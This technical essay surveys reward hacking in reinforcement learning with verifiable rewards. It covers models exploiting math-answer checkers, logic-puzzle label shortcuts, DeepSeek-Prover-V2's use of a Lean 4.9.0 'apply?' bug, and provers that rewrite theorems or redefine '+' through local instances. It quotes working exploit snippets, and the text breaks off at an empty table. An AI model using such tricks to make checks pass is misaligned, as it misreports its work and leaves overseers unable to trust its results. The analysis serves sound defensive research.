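If a fraction p of all answers are false positives, the chance of finding none among 500 is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.6%, so the result of Cai and colleagues supports a 95% upper bound of about 0.6%. As a share of the 240 or so wrong answers, the bound is about 1.2%. Both bounds apply to answers like those in the test, which came from a model that this checker had never rewarded.

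Suppose a model uses a loophole by chance in one of every 10,000 outputs. A test of 500 outputs has about a 95% chance (0.9999⁵⁰⁰) of missing it. A training run of 500 steps, with 256 problems per step and 16 outputs per problem, produces 2,048,000 outputs, so the loophole would appear about 205 times even if the model learned nothing from it.

A random test would need about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of including the loophole, and someone would still have to notice it. Searching for loopholes directly is more efficient. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the verifier before training, which means feeding it many generated inputs to find ones it wrongly accepts. Xin's rewrites do something similar for mathematical answers.

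### How one accepted sample spreads

Training maximizes the probability that the verifier accepts a response. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) separates correct responses from accepted errors, which gives

P(accepted) = P(correct and accepted) + P(wrong and accepted)

The model can raise the total by increasing either term. The second term starts tiny, so most of the early improvement comes from the first. But on problems the model can't solve, it can increase only the second.

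Suppose one response in a group of 16 uses the loophole and the other 15 are honest failures. The mean reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is √15/16, so the accepted response gets an advantage of

(1 − 1/16) / (√15/16) = √15 ≈ 3.9

and each of the others gets about −0.26. If the verifier accepts k of the 16 responses, each accepted one gets √((16 − k)/k), which is 1 when k is 8. A false positive on a problem the model otherwise fails therefore gets almost four times the advantage of a correct answer to a problem it solves half the time.

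A simplified model shows how the behavior can spread from there. Treat the language model as choosing between two strategies, using the loophole or trying honestly. A multiplicative-weights update multiplies the probability of each strategy by e raised to η times its average reward, where η is a learning rate, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Let a be the share of loophole attempts that the verifier accepts, and s the share of honest attempts that it accepts. The odds o of using the loophole change at each step as follows:

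o_new = o_old · e^(η(a − s))

If the loophole always works and honest attempts earn nothing, then a − s = 1 and the odds grow exponentially. With η = 0.1 and a starting frequency of 1 in 10,000, the loophole appears in 1% of responses after 46 steps, 50% after 92 and 99% after 138. During the first 46 steps, someone reading a few dozen responses would probably see nothing wrong. Reaching 50% takes 184 steps if honest attempts succeed half the time, and 921 if they succeed 90% of the time.

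The choice of η is arbitrary, so these step counts are not predictions. Real training also learns only from responses the model samples, and with 4,096 responses per step, a behavior with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 appears at first in about one step out of three. Many training setups also limit how much a single update can change the model, or penalize it for moving far from its starting point. These measures slow the growth, but they apply to correct methods as well as loopholes.

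### A more accurate verifier that made a worse reward

The experiments in *From Accuracy to Robustness* show that a static test can reveal little about training. To recover correct answers that Math-Verify rejects, the paper used a small language model to recheck the rejected responses. With an off-the-shelf 1.5-billion-parameter model as the second verifier, the trained model averaged 57.3 on six mathematics benchmarks, against 55.0 with Math-Verify alone.

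Fine-tuning the second verifier raised its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62 on responses that Math-Verify had not accepted. But during training, its reward diverged from GPT-4o's grades after about 450 iterations. The model being trained had learned to answer with a single character such as `{`, or with long stretches of gibberish. The model's benchmark average peaked at 55.6 and later collapsed. On the Skywork-OR1 dataset, training with the fine-tuned verifier gave 55.5, compared with 58.7 for Math-Verify alone.

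Afterwards the researchers tried 13 kinds of junk answer on a range of verifiers. The fine-tuned verifier accepted empty symbols such as `{` in 29.5% of cases. The off-the-shelf version accepted them in 23.6%, yet no model had exploited it during training. The researchers suggest that their models were too weak to find its flaws. This is a little odd, because both training runs started from the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, which found the `{` trick in the run with the fine-tuned verifier. They report only one run with the off-the-shelf version, and the model may not have sampled the trick often enough before that run ended.

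A third verifier, xVerify, gives its verdict without writing out reasoning first. It accepted about 1% or less of the junk answers in the main comparison, and during training against it, the reward it gave stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. So a model-based verifier doesn't have to fail, but its accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to whether it will.

### Which errors a model can learn to exploit

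An error is systematic if it depends on some property of the response other than its correctness, such as its format or a particular word, and random otherwise. Gupta and Joshi take this distinction from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a controlled study of verifier errors.

Random errors weaken the training signal without changing its direction, up to a point. If the verifier accepts wrong answers at a rate ρ₊ and rejects correct ones at a rate ρ₋, the expected reward is

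E[r̃ | r*] = ρ₊ + (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) · r*

The first term is the same for every response, so subtracting the group average removes it. The factor in brackets shrinks the difference between correct and wrong answers. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, for example, 70% of the difference remains. If the two rates add up to 100%, the difference disappears and the model has nothing to learn from.

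Some models can learn despite a surprising amount of this noise. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% when it was trained with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% flipped, so the formula does not account for every factor.

With systematic errors, the accepted wrong answers have something in common, and training can reinforce it. Cai and colleagues express this as a covariance. Let G be the direction in which an update moves the model to make a response more likely, and w the weight that the verifier's reward gives to that update. Then

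E[wG | r*] = E[w | r*] · E[G | r*] + Cov(w, G | r*)

When errors are random, the covariance is zero, and the corrections that Cai and colleagues derive from known error rates work as intended. If the verifier accepts wrong answers of a certain style more often than others, the covariance keeps moving the model toward that style even after correcting for the average error rate. For such errors, Cai and colleagues recommend fixing the verifier or estimating its reliability separately for different kinds of response.

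*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and deliberately added errors to the verifier. Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. Systematic false positives made performance level off early or collapse, depending on what triggered the false positives.

In the results that Gupta and Joshi cite, accuracy after training was 85.6% with a clean verifier. It was 0.6% when the verifier also accepted wrong answers containing a trigger, the word "python", and 64.3% when the trigger was "Certainly" at the start of the answer. The models did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The damage tracked the product of how often the model used the trigger before training and how much reward the trigger added.

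An exploitable trigger must therefore appear often enough for training to reinforce it and also bring more reward than honest attempts do (a > s in the notation above). A trigger that works half the time fails the second condition once honest attempts succeed more than half the time, as they soon would on simple sums.

The off-by-one loophole is also unlikely to become a habit, because a model that gets that close could usually give the correct answer and earn the same reward. Answering 0 when the reference is an equation ending in "= 0" is more dangerous, because it works however hard the problem is.

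Even false negatives can teach a model unintended habits. In one of the arithmetic experiments, the checker rejected correct answers written in English, and the model learned to answer in Chinese. Once a model has learned a trigger, the habit is hard to remove. Replacing the faulty verifier with a trusted one at every tenth step turned an early plateau into a delay. But preventing collapse took a trusted verifier at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

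### Models that listed labels instead of finding rules

In those experiments the researchers had planted the error. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied the logic-puzzle loophole mentioned earlier, which arose from an ordinary way of checking answers. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars and labels every train eastbound or westbound. The model must write a short logical rule that explains the labels. If train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west, these two answers both pass a checker that only compares labels:

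```
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).

eastbound(train0). westbound(train1).
```

The first answer is the rule that a train goes east if it has a red car. The second just repeats the labels from the question. A more elaborate version looks like a rule but names particular cars, for example "a train goes east if it has car0_1 or car10_1". GPT-5 produced an answer of this kind.

Helff and colleagues detect such answers by renaming the trains and cars, leaving the colors and other properties unchanged, and running the checker again. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails because those names no longer exist. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the original check but fails the renamed one.

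They gave each model 1,000 puzzles, 250 at each of four difficulty levels:

| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 | Hard puzzles solved honestly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 83 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 2% |

The models that the researchers classify as trained without RLVR took no shortcuts. These include GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the three Ministral reasoning models. About 92% of the shortcuts were in the harder half of the puzzles, where honest attempts usually fail. GPT-5 nano took shortcuts on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles.

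The comparison between models suggests that RLVR causes shortcuts, but the evidence is uneven. GPT-5 nano accounts for nearly three quarters of the 500 shortcuts, and two OLMo models trained with RLVR took none. For OpenAI's models, the researchers had to presume which training method the company used. The Ministral models may have had fewer chances to take a shortcut, since only about half of their answers were syntactically valid. The two larger OLMo models are a better comparison because OLMo-3.1 came from the same setup as OLMo-3, with more RLVR. Shortcuts rose from 0 in OLMo-3 to 13 in OLMo-3.1.

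The best evidence comes from Helff and colleagues, who trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps. The runs were identical except that the first used the original check for reward and the second used the renamed check. In the first run, scores under the two checks rose together until about step 250. The score under the original check then kept rising while the score under the renamed check leveled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points out of a possible 10. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero.

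The result comes from one domain and one small model, and the researchers leave open how far it extends to mathematics. But some symbolic math checkers have a similar flaw: they accept an unfactored polynomial as its own factorization.

### How well answer checkers have survived training

No comparable case exists for a rule-based mathematics checker with a natural flaw, although many groups have trained against such checkers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, the Math-Verify run on Skywork-OR1 lasted 700 steps, with 1,024 problems per step and eight responses to each problem. The checker graded more than five million responses, and the researchers found no sign that the model had exploited it.

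Results on other tests support the same view. Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a rule-based checker and raised its average on six benchmarks from 25.2 to 41.1. With a language-model judge, the average reached only 29.6. A rule-based checker also graded the benchmarks, so in principle a loophole could have inflated both the reward and the final score.

Benchmark gains can also mislead. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. One explanation is that the model had already seen the benchmark. Those gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer exam whose integer answers leave little room for checker tricks. Cai and colleagues' rule-trained model more than doubled its AIME 2025 score, from 5.8 to 13.5, which is good evidence that it learned some mathematics.

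Some systematic false positives also stay harmless. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which weak tests for programming problems accepted some wrong programs. The tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on separate problems by only 0.20, and the share of false positives did not grow over 800 steps. Apparently the model learned no common pattern from the wrong programs that passed.

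However, the searches for exploitation have been fairly weak. The samples of 1,000 problems in *From Accuracy to Robustness* could easily miss a loophole present in 0.1% of responses. Captions in the appendix also describe the trusted reward as a judgment made "by combining with GPT-4o". If this means that GPT-4o reviewed only the answers the rules had rejected, as the second verifier did in training, the comparison could not have revealed any wrong answers that the rules had accepted.

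Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has directly measured how a verifier's false positives change as a model trains against it. Of the 46 studies in their survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, and few use one with more than 32 billion parameters. GPT-5 mini took more shortcuts at higher reasoning effort, which suggests that longer training and more capable models might expose loopholes that these experiments did not.

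Answer checkers have a good record, most likely because exploiting their loopholes usually earns less reward than honest work. Training problems tend to have short answers, models solve a fair share of them, and most tricks work only on certain kinds of answer. Proof checking has less of this protection. A bug that makes Lean report success without a proof, like the one behind the DeepSeek-Prover-V2 cases, can work on any theorem, and honest attempts at hard theorems almost never earn a reward. In the notation above, a is close to 1 and s is close to 0.

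## Unfinished proofs that are reported as complete

A Lean file can compile without errors while one of its proofs is missing. Lean allows this on purpose, because people usually write long proofs by leaving gaps and filling them in later. They mark each gap with `sorry`:

```
theorem wrong : 1 + 1 = 3 := by
  sorry
```

Lean's elaborator replaces `sorry` with the axiom `sorryAx`, which supplies an element of any type and therefore a proof of any proposition. For a theorem stating `1 + 1 = 3`, the finished term is roughly `sorryAx (1 + 1 = 3)`. Its type matches the statement, so the kernel accepts it and Lean adds the theorem to the environment, where later theorems can use it. Lean prints "declaration uses 'sorry'", but as a warning, not an error, so an ordinary build still succeeds.

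Developers of AI provers also rely on Lean accepting `sorry` in place of a proof. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) had the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V3 write proof sketches in which every intermediate claim ended in `sorry`. A smaller prover model with 7 billion parameters then tried to replace the gaps with proofs. Lean can check that the claims in such a sketch fit together before anyone has proved them. But this means a proof can be incomplete even when Lean reports no errors, so the harness has to distinguish incomplete proofs from finished ones.

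### Three tests for a gap

The simplest test is to search the model's output for the word "sorry". This rejects a valid proof if a comment contains the word. More seriously, it misses tactics that insert `sorryAx` themselves, such as `apply?`, which searches the library for lemmas that might apply to the current goal and prints them as suggestions. If none of them finishes the goal, `apply?` fills it with a hidden `sorry`. Eric Wieser gave the likely reason in a thread that Jiang (2025) opened on the Lean community's forum, titled *DeepSeek-Prover V2*: without the hidden `sorry`, people would get an annoying "unsolved goals" error about the goal they were working on.

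A text search can also look for `apply?`, if its author knows that the tactic does this. *ProofGate*, a tool for auditing published proofs, checks for banned tactics but also inspects the axioms.

The second test reads Lean's messages and rejects the proof if they include an error or the `sorry` warning. This normally catches `apply?`, because the warning depends on the finished term and not on the words in the file. The test works only if Lean prints the warning and the harness receives it.

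The third test is to look up the theorem by name after Lean has processed the file. The command `#print axioms wrong` lists `sorryAx` for the example above, and if no theorem with that name exists, Lean reports an unknown constant. The harness has to require output confirming that the theorem exists and doesn't depend on `sorryAx`, because a file that ends early with the command `#exit` may produce no error or warning.

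### How Lean 4.9.0 lost the warning

In Lean 4.9.0, this file produces a list of suggestions from `apply?` but no error or warning:

```
theorem f : False := by
  have := Type _
  apply?
```

`Type _` leaves Lean to infer which universe is meant. Nothing in this proof determines that, so Lean replaces the universe's number with a variable, called a universe parameter. A proof may not introduce a universe parameter that its statement lacks, and the statement `False` has none, so Lean should have reported an error.

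Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, traced the silence through Lean's source code:

1. `apply?` finds no lemma that proves `False`, so it fills the goal with a `sorryAx` that carries the label "synthetic". Lean uses synthetic sorries as stand-ins after something has gone wrong, and the code that creates one is supposed to report an error first. `apply?` didn't.

2. The elaborator finds the stray universe parameter and raises an error. The error message quotes part of the proof, which contains the synthetic `sorry`. Lean suppresses messages of this kind, on the assumption that an earlier error has already explained the problem.

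3. The suppressed error still stops the elaborator. Lean therefore never reaches the step that would have sent the proof to the kernel and printed the `sorry` warning.

The trick needs both parts. With `apply?` alone, Lean 4.9.0 prints the `sorry` warning, and with the stray universe alone it prints the universe error. Together they produce a file that looks clean and a theorem that doesn't exist. Forum users ran the usual checks on it:

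| Check in Lean 4.9.0 | Result |
|---|---|
| VS Code, the usual editor for Lean | no errors or warnings |
| a build set to fail on any warning | success |
| lean4checker | success |
| `#print axioms f` | unknown constant |
| using `f` to prove something else | unknown identifier |

The success of lean4checker looks alarming, but the tool replays only the theorems stored in the compiled file, and `f` was not among them.

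Kim Morrison called this a user interface bug, not a soundness bug, because nobody could use the apparent proof of `False` to prove anything else. That is correct, since the kernel never received the proof. But a harness that bases rewards on messages can still be exploited, because it rewards the absence of an error message whether or not a theorem exists.

### The fix, and the cost of upgrading

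This pattern had already stopped working in Lean 4.13.0 when the bug became known in May 2025. A change to the elaborator had moved the universe check later, so Lean added the theorem and printed the `sorry` warning as usual. The fault in `apply?` remained, however, and Zhu found and reported an odd recursive definition containing `apply?` that still produced no message in the then-current version. Lean's developers fixed this in a release candidate for version 4.20.0. Ammanamanchi and colleagues date the bug to versions before 4.20.0, which is correct for the underlying fault, but the pattern in DeepSeek's proofs works only up to 4.12.0.

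DeepSeek was vulnerable because it tested its proofs with Lean 4.9.0, then about ten months old, in the same environment it had used for its previous prover. Staying on an old version can be reasonable, because a model trained on old lemma names would lose a good part of its score after an upgrade, for reasons unrelated to mathematics. When a forum user, RexWang, ran DeepSeek's published solutions to one benchmark in Lean 4.19.0, 73 of them failed, mostly because lemmas in the library had been renamed.

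### How Lean users found the false proofs

DeepSeek released two versions of its prover at the end of April 2025, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. Ren and colleagues reported that the large one solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. In a passage headed "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning", they added that the 7B model unexpectedly solved 13 problems that the large one had missed, which brought the total to 62. They found that the 7B model often used a function called `Cardinal.toNat`, which seemed to help it with problems about the sizes of finite sets. An appendix gave two examples.

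`Cardinal.toNat` converts a cardinal number, which measures the size of a possibly infinite set, into a natural number. Lean has a separate type of cardinals in every universe. A proof that turns a natural number into a cardinal and back gives Lean no way to tell which universe it means, and this supplies the stray parameter that the trick needs. Jason Rute posted a short proof with the same structure, claiming that any two natural numbers n and m are equal. It is a chain of three equations, in which toNat(n) stands for turning n into a cardinal and back:

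n = toNat(n) = toNat(m) = m

The first and last equations are true and trivial. The middle one is the whole claim, and `apply?` covers the gap.

On May 1, Wang Jingting pointed out in Jiang's thread that both appendix proofs used `apply?` and seemed to do nothing else of substance. Rute agreed that something was wrong, because the proof ignored most of the problem's assumptions. Pietro Monticone tested both proofs in Lean 4.9.0 and confirmed that they were incomplete. A checking server built for Kimina, a rival prover, also classified the first proof as valid only with a `sorry`.

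Auguste Poiroux then rechecked all of DeepSeek's published solutions to miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 competition problems, and reported no issues. Five minutes later, Monticone noticed an unfinished `apply?` proof among them. Poiroux had used Lean 4.9.0 and relied on its messages, as DeepSeek had, so the recheck repeated the original mistake.

The group needed another day to find the cause. They first suspected the program that passes messages from Lean to the harness, then a limit of 500 messages in VS Code, since `apply?` can print hundreds of suggestions. Zhu initially thought the universe problem and `apply?` had appeared in the same proof by coincidence. After reproducing the missing messages in a fresh Lean 4.9.0 project, Zhu withdrew this and concluded that the 7B model had found and exploited the bug.

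The three documented cases are these:

- `putnam_2005_a4` and `putnam_2007_b4`, the two appendix examples, both by the 7B model. According to Monticone, the first would not have compiled even with `sorry` in place of `apply?`, and the second had another error just before `apply?`. The same silence hid these errors too. (Zhu could not get one of the two to run as printed, apparently because its indentation was wrong.)

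- `algebra_amgm_prod1toneq1_sum1tongeqn`, from the validation half of miniF2F. The problem is to show that n nonnegative numbers whose product is 1 have a sum of at least n. Here the stray universe came from the expression `Type*`.

The miniF2F proof reduces the problem to the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, which would be a sensible plan, and then uses `apply?` on that inequality. However, the inequality is false as written. It raises the product to the power 1/m, where m is a natural number, so Lean uses whole-number division and gets an exponent of 0 for every m above 1. Any number to the power 0 is 1 in Lean, so the inequality would require any two or more nonnegative numbers to have an average of at least 1.

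The other 438 of DeepSeek's 439 published miniF2F solutions passed an axiom check in Lean 4.9.0, although one needed almost 18 GB of memory.

Huajian Xin, a co-author of the paper, explained in Jiang's thread that the harness for the previous prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, relied on warning messages, and that V2 should have used the same method. Rute (2025) went through the standard checks for DeepSeek in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*. Building the files would have missed the bug, and so would lean4checker alone. `#print axioms` would have caught it, but only because Lean would have reported that the theorem didn't exist.

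### What changed in DeepSeek's results

DeepSeek's PutnamBench count later fell from 49 to 47 for a reason unrelated to `apply?`. George Tsoukalas, who maintains the leaderboard, checked all 49 submitted proofs with a tool that compares each compiled theorem with the original statement, and all of them passed. But he found mistakes in two of the formal statements that made the problems much easier than they should have been. On the corrected statements, the count was 47 of 657. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026), a paper about a later prover, still lists the result as 47.

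The bug affected the extra problems credited to the 7B model. DeepSeek revised its paper in the summer of 2025. According to users in Jiang's thread that August, the new version acknowledged that the 7B model had used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems, and noted that the behavior did not appear in the 671B model's outputs. The first version had presented this reward hacking as a skill the model had discovered. DeepSeek also removed the false miniF2F proof from its published archive, which reduced the number of solved problems in that category from 18 of 18 to 17 of 18. The proof did not count toward the headline miniF2F score of 88.9%, which comes from the test half of the benchmark.

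### Did training select the trick?

Ren and colleagues used Lean's verdicts in both expert iteration and reinforcement learning. In expert iteration, they had the current model attempt unsolved problems, then fine-tuned the next model on the attempts that Lean accepted. In reinforcement learning, the model made 32 attempts at each of 256 problems per step. Either method could have reinforced the trick of getting unfinished proofs accepted.

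The forum discussion overlooked how the results table in the paper's first version divides the 222 solved validation problems. DeepSeek solved 220 of them during training, and the 671B model added two afterwards. Neither of those two is in the category that contained the false proof, so the harness had accepted a solution to the problem with the false proof during training. The revised table counts that problem as unsolved, so DeepSeek apparently never had a valid solution. Under the rules of expert iteration, the accepted proof would have gone into the fine-tuning data.

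One forum user took the change from 18 to 17 as a sign that the false proof came from the 671B model, which would contradict DeepSeek's claim that only the small model used the trick. But the paper credits the solutions found during training to DeepSeek-V3 working with a 7B prover, so there is probably no contradiction.

A second clue is in the benchmark scores of the released 7B model. It can write a proof directly or reason in words first, and reasoning first normally helps:

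| 7B model | Writes proof directly | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| miniF2F test problems, 8,192 attempts each | 75.0% | 82.0% |
| ProofNet test problems (undergraduate textbooks), 1,024 attempts each | 24.7% | 29.6% |
| PutnamBench, 1,024 attempts each | 23 solved | 11 solved |

On PutnamBench the order is reversed, and in the direct mode the 7B model even beat the 671B model, which solved 16 problems. The surprising results that the paper attributed to `Cardinal.toNat` came from this mode. The reversal would make sense if the 7B model had learned a loophole mainly in the direct mode. Such a loophole should matter most on PutnamBench, because honest attempts there almost always fail.

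Huajian Xin recalled that he had not seen `apply?` in any proof by DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, although that model had the same test environment and could have used the tactic too. Something in the training of V2 made the tactic more common.

However, only one of the 439 published miniF2F solutions uses `apply?`, which is harder to reconcile with a strong effect of training. Rute found this puzzling because a trick that can prove anything should be widespread, and Leni Aniva suggested that training had stopped too early for it to become dominant. A better explanation may be that the trick needs two parts. In Lean 4.9.0, `apply?` without a stray universe normally produces the warning and gets no reward, so a model has to produce both parts in one proof by chance before training can reinforce them. On miniF2F, honest proofs also succeeded often enough to compete with the trick.

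DeepSeek also fine-tuned the 671B model on proofs from expert iteration, but reports that this model did not use `Cardinal.toNat` in this way. Perhaps the trick was more useful to the small model, or perhaps the small model's own training reinforced it. The paper describes using reinforcement learning to improve the mode that reasons first, while the trick appeared in the direct mode, which was trained mostly through expert iteration. If a training stage is responsible, expert iteration still seems more likely than reinforcement learning.

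So training very probably accepted at least one proof that used the trick, and the pattern of scores suggests that the trick then became more common in the 7B model. This evidence is stronger than the published proofs alone, but weaker than the paired training runs of Helff and colleagues on logic puzzles. A comparable experiment would train the 7B model twice, once with the faulty harness and once with a harness that confirms the theorem exists, and count how often `apply?` and a stray universe appear together. Nobody has published such an experiment, or a record of how the trick's frequency changed during DeepSeek's training.

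A commenter in Rute's thread thought that any model trained by reinforcement learning would behave this way once it found an exploit by chance, and advised laboratories to use the strictest available checks during training, even if this is slower. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give the same advice. If a loophole gets into the fine-tuning data, patching the final evaluation corrects the score but doesn't remove the model's habit of using the loophole.

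### A clean axiom list and an empty goal list

While investigating the DeepSeek proofs, Zhu found a second bug that defeats the opposite test, `#print axioms`. In Lean 4.19.0, then new, a theorem claiming `False` can again combine a stray universe with a gap, this time an ordinary `sorry`. Lean correctly reports an error, but `#print axioms` then reports that the theorem does not depend on any axioms.

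The cause was a change that let Lean process parts of a file in parallel. Lean added the failed theorem to one table of declarations but not to the one the kernel uses, and the axiom command skipped anything missing from the kernel's table. Lean 4.18.0 still listed `sorryAx` correctly. A harness that checked only the axiom list would have accepted the false theorem in 4.19.0 and rejected it in 4.9.0, while one that checked only messages would have done the reverse. Zhu therefore recommended using both tests, but cautioned that a future model might find a bug that passes both.

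Gaps have also slipped through in the Lean REPL, a program that lets other software send code to Lean and read the replies. In its command mode, the REPL processes whole theorems. In its tactic mode, a prover sends one tactic at a time and sees which goals remain, which is convenient for searching. A harness may then conclude that the proof is finished when no goals are left. That conclusion can be wrong, because the proof term may still contain an unfilled hole, or may appeal to the very claim it is supposed to prove. Shortly before the DeepSeek release, the REPL's maintainers had fixed bugs of this kind in tactic mode, including one that involved wrong self-application, as Poiroux recalled in Jiang's thread. Wieser supplied a test case:

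```
theorem foo : 1 = 0 := by
  let rec bar : 1 = 0 := by apply?
  exact bar
```

In the repaired tactic mode, no goals remain after the last line, but the REPL inspects the term and reports it as incomplete because it contains a metavariable, Lean's name for a hole in a term. Aniva objected that holes are normal in the middle of a proof, so the check makes sense only if the harness is told when the proof is meant to be complete. Command mode had no comparable check at the time and only passed on Lean's messages, so it could not help DeepSeek.

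These bugs also affected comparisons between provers. *Prover Agent* (2025), a paper about a system that combines several models, reports that the `apply?` bug and a REPL bug could each cause invalid proofs to be accepted. The system's developers reran a competing prover, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, to get a baseline they could trust, and used the scores from DeepSeek's revised paper.

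## Proofs of a statement the model has altered

A proof can be complete and use no extra axioms, yet deserve no reward because it proves a different statement from the one the problem asked for. The kernel can't detect this, because it checks the proof against whatever statement the file contains, and a model that writes the file also writes that statement.

A harness can store the theorem statement and paste only the model's proof beneath it. But hard proofs often need helper lemmas, which have to come before the theorem, so many harnesses let the model write much more than the proof. Some of these harnesses then check very little. During proof search, *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) scores complete model-written proofs by whether they compile and contain no `sorry`, and neither test compares the result with the original problem.

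### Models that rewrote the theorem

The simplest trick is to change the theorem being proved. In *GAR*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained two models against each other. One combined existing problems into harder ones, a third model translated these into Lean, and the other model in the pair, a prover, wrote 16 proofs for each. With no penalty for changing the statement, the share of theorems with at least one proof that did so rose from 42.94% to 74.11% over four training steps, as the prover learned to simplify statements.

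These shares count a theorem if even one of its 16 proofs had an altered statement. If every proof were equally likely to have one, a rate of 3.4% per proof would produce the first figure and 8.1% the second. The problems also became harder during training, which may explain part of the rise.

With a penalty, the share stayed below 40%. Wang and colleagues penalized alterations rather than banning them, because they thought a ban would suppress the model's useful habit of correcting itself. They cut the prover's reward for an altered statement from 1 to 0.5, and reduced the reward of the model that composed the problems when its problems provoked alterations. However, the prover's training algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a single reward of 0.5 among fifteen zeros gives the same advantage as a single reward of 1. The reduced reward therefore doesn't penalize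 successful alterations on problems the prover can't solve honestly.

### Changing the meaning without changing the text

A harness can catch edited theorems by comparing the text with the original. In May 2025, shortly after Lean users had found the false DeepSeek proofs, Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, posted two lines that would defeat this comparison:

```
local instance instNatAdd : Add Nat := ⟨Nat.mul⟩
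theorem foo : 1 + 0 = 0 := by rfl
```

The symbol `+` has no fixed meaning in Lean. When the elaborator reaches `1 + 0`, it looks for an instance, a declaration that tells Lean which operation to use for a particular type. Lean's library has an instance for natural numbers that uses `Nat.add`. The first line above adds another that uses `Nat.mul`, and Lean tries the newest instance first. The left side of the theorem becomes roughly

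```
@HAdd.hAdd Nat Nat Nat (@instHAdd Nat instNatAdd) 1 0
```

The kernel unfolds `instNatAdd` to multiplication and computes 1 · 0 = 0. The statement reduces to 0 = 0, which `rfl` proves. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, since the theorem it checks is true.

As Rute points out, the usual checks all pass:

- The ordinary build, `lake build`, succeeds because the file contains no errors and no `sorry`.

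- lean4checker finds both declarations valid, since anyone may define a new operation on natural numbers.

- `#print axioms foo` finds no axioms. The new instance is a definition, and the proof is a computation.

- `#check foo` and `#print foo` both display `1 + 0 = 0`. Lean prints the term in readable notation, which turns the addition function back into `+` and hides the instance.

Lean's `pp.explicit` option prints the hidden parts, but a reader would still have to notice that the instance is `instNatAdd` and not the library's `instAddNat`.

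`local` limits the new instance to this file. If someone imports `foo` into another file and tries to use it to prove 1 + 0 = 0, Lean reports a type mismatch, because `+` means addition again. A harness that examines only the submitted file does not run this test.

Lean users had discussed the same weakness two years earlier in *PSA about trusting Lean proofs*, a thread started by Limperg (2023). Kevin Buzzard wasn't too worried about abuse of notation, because even if a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to a million lines, people could easily inspect its short statement. Eric Wieser replied that he could prove 2 + 2 = 5 by hiding, somewhere in those million lines, an instance that makes every sum equal 5. Tracing the instances behind a statement can mean reading thousands of lines.

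Martin Dvořák then sketched a defense for this theorem. The reader defines natural numbers, addition, multiplication and powers from scratch, then uses the suspicious theorem to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for these new numbers. This requires proving that the new addition agrees with Lean's `+`, which is impossible if `+` always gives 5. Dvořák's sketch leaves the lemmas for this step unproved. The method is reasonable for one famous theorem but impractical for thousands of training problems.

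### The jump in Meituan's training run

Rute warned that models trained by reinforcement learning could easily find exploits like the local instance and learn to repeat them. Ten months later, Wang, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Meituan reported in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* that something like this had happened with a prover that has 560 billion parameters and can call Lean while it works. About 80 steps into reinforcement learning, the share of training attempts that passed rose abruptly.

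The harness ran the file through Lean and checked that the target theorem's definition still matched the original. The model could edit everything around the theorem, because legitimate proofs may need helper lemmas and extra commands, and it learned to cheat through those edits.

The researchers wrote a stricter check, put it into the reward and resumed training from step 80. They then had a model from each run write proofs for 1,024 training problems:

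| Proofs that pass | Original reward, step 100 | Repaired reward, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Lean | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| Lean and the comparison of the target theorem | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| both of these and the new check | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

Lean accepted 1,003 proofs. Only four of them failed the comparison of the target theorem, so the harness would have accepted the other 999 under the original reward. Of those 999, 713 (71%) failed the new check. The reward had always included the theorem comparison, so it gave the model little incentive to edit the theorem itself and plenty to edit its surroundings.

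This is evidence of the strongest grade, and for proof assistants it is much better than the evidence on DeepSeek. The two runs started from the same point and differed mainly in the reward, and cheating grew in the run whose reward allowed it. The cheating also seems to have displaced real proofs, since the model from that run produced 286 that passed every check and the other model produced 499.

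Of the second model's 702 proofs that passed the two old checks, 203 (29%) failed the new one. The model may have kept behavior it learned before step 80. The new check may also have rejected some legitimate proofs, and *LongCat-Flash-Prover* doesn't estimate how often this happens.

### Nine patterns

The researchers sorted the cheating into nine patterns, listed below. Their new check is meant to catch all of them, but most have a simpler remedy, shown in the last column. The compiled statement is the type that Lean stores after elaborating the theorem.

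| Pattern | What the model changes | What else would catch it |
|---|---|---|
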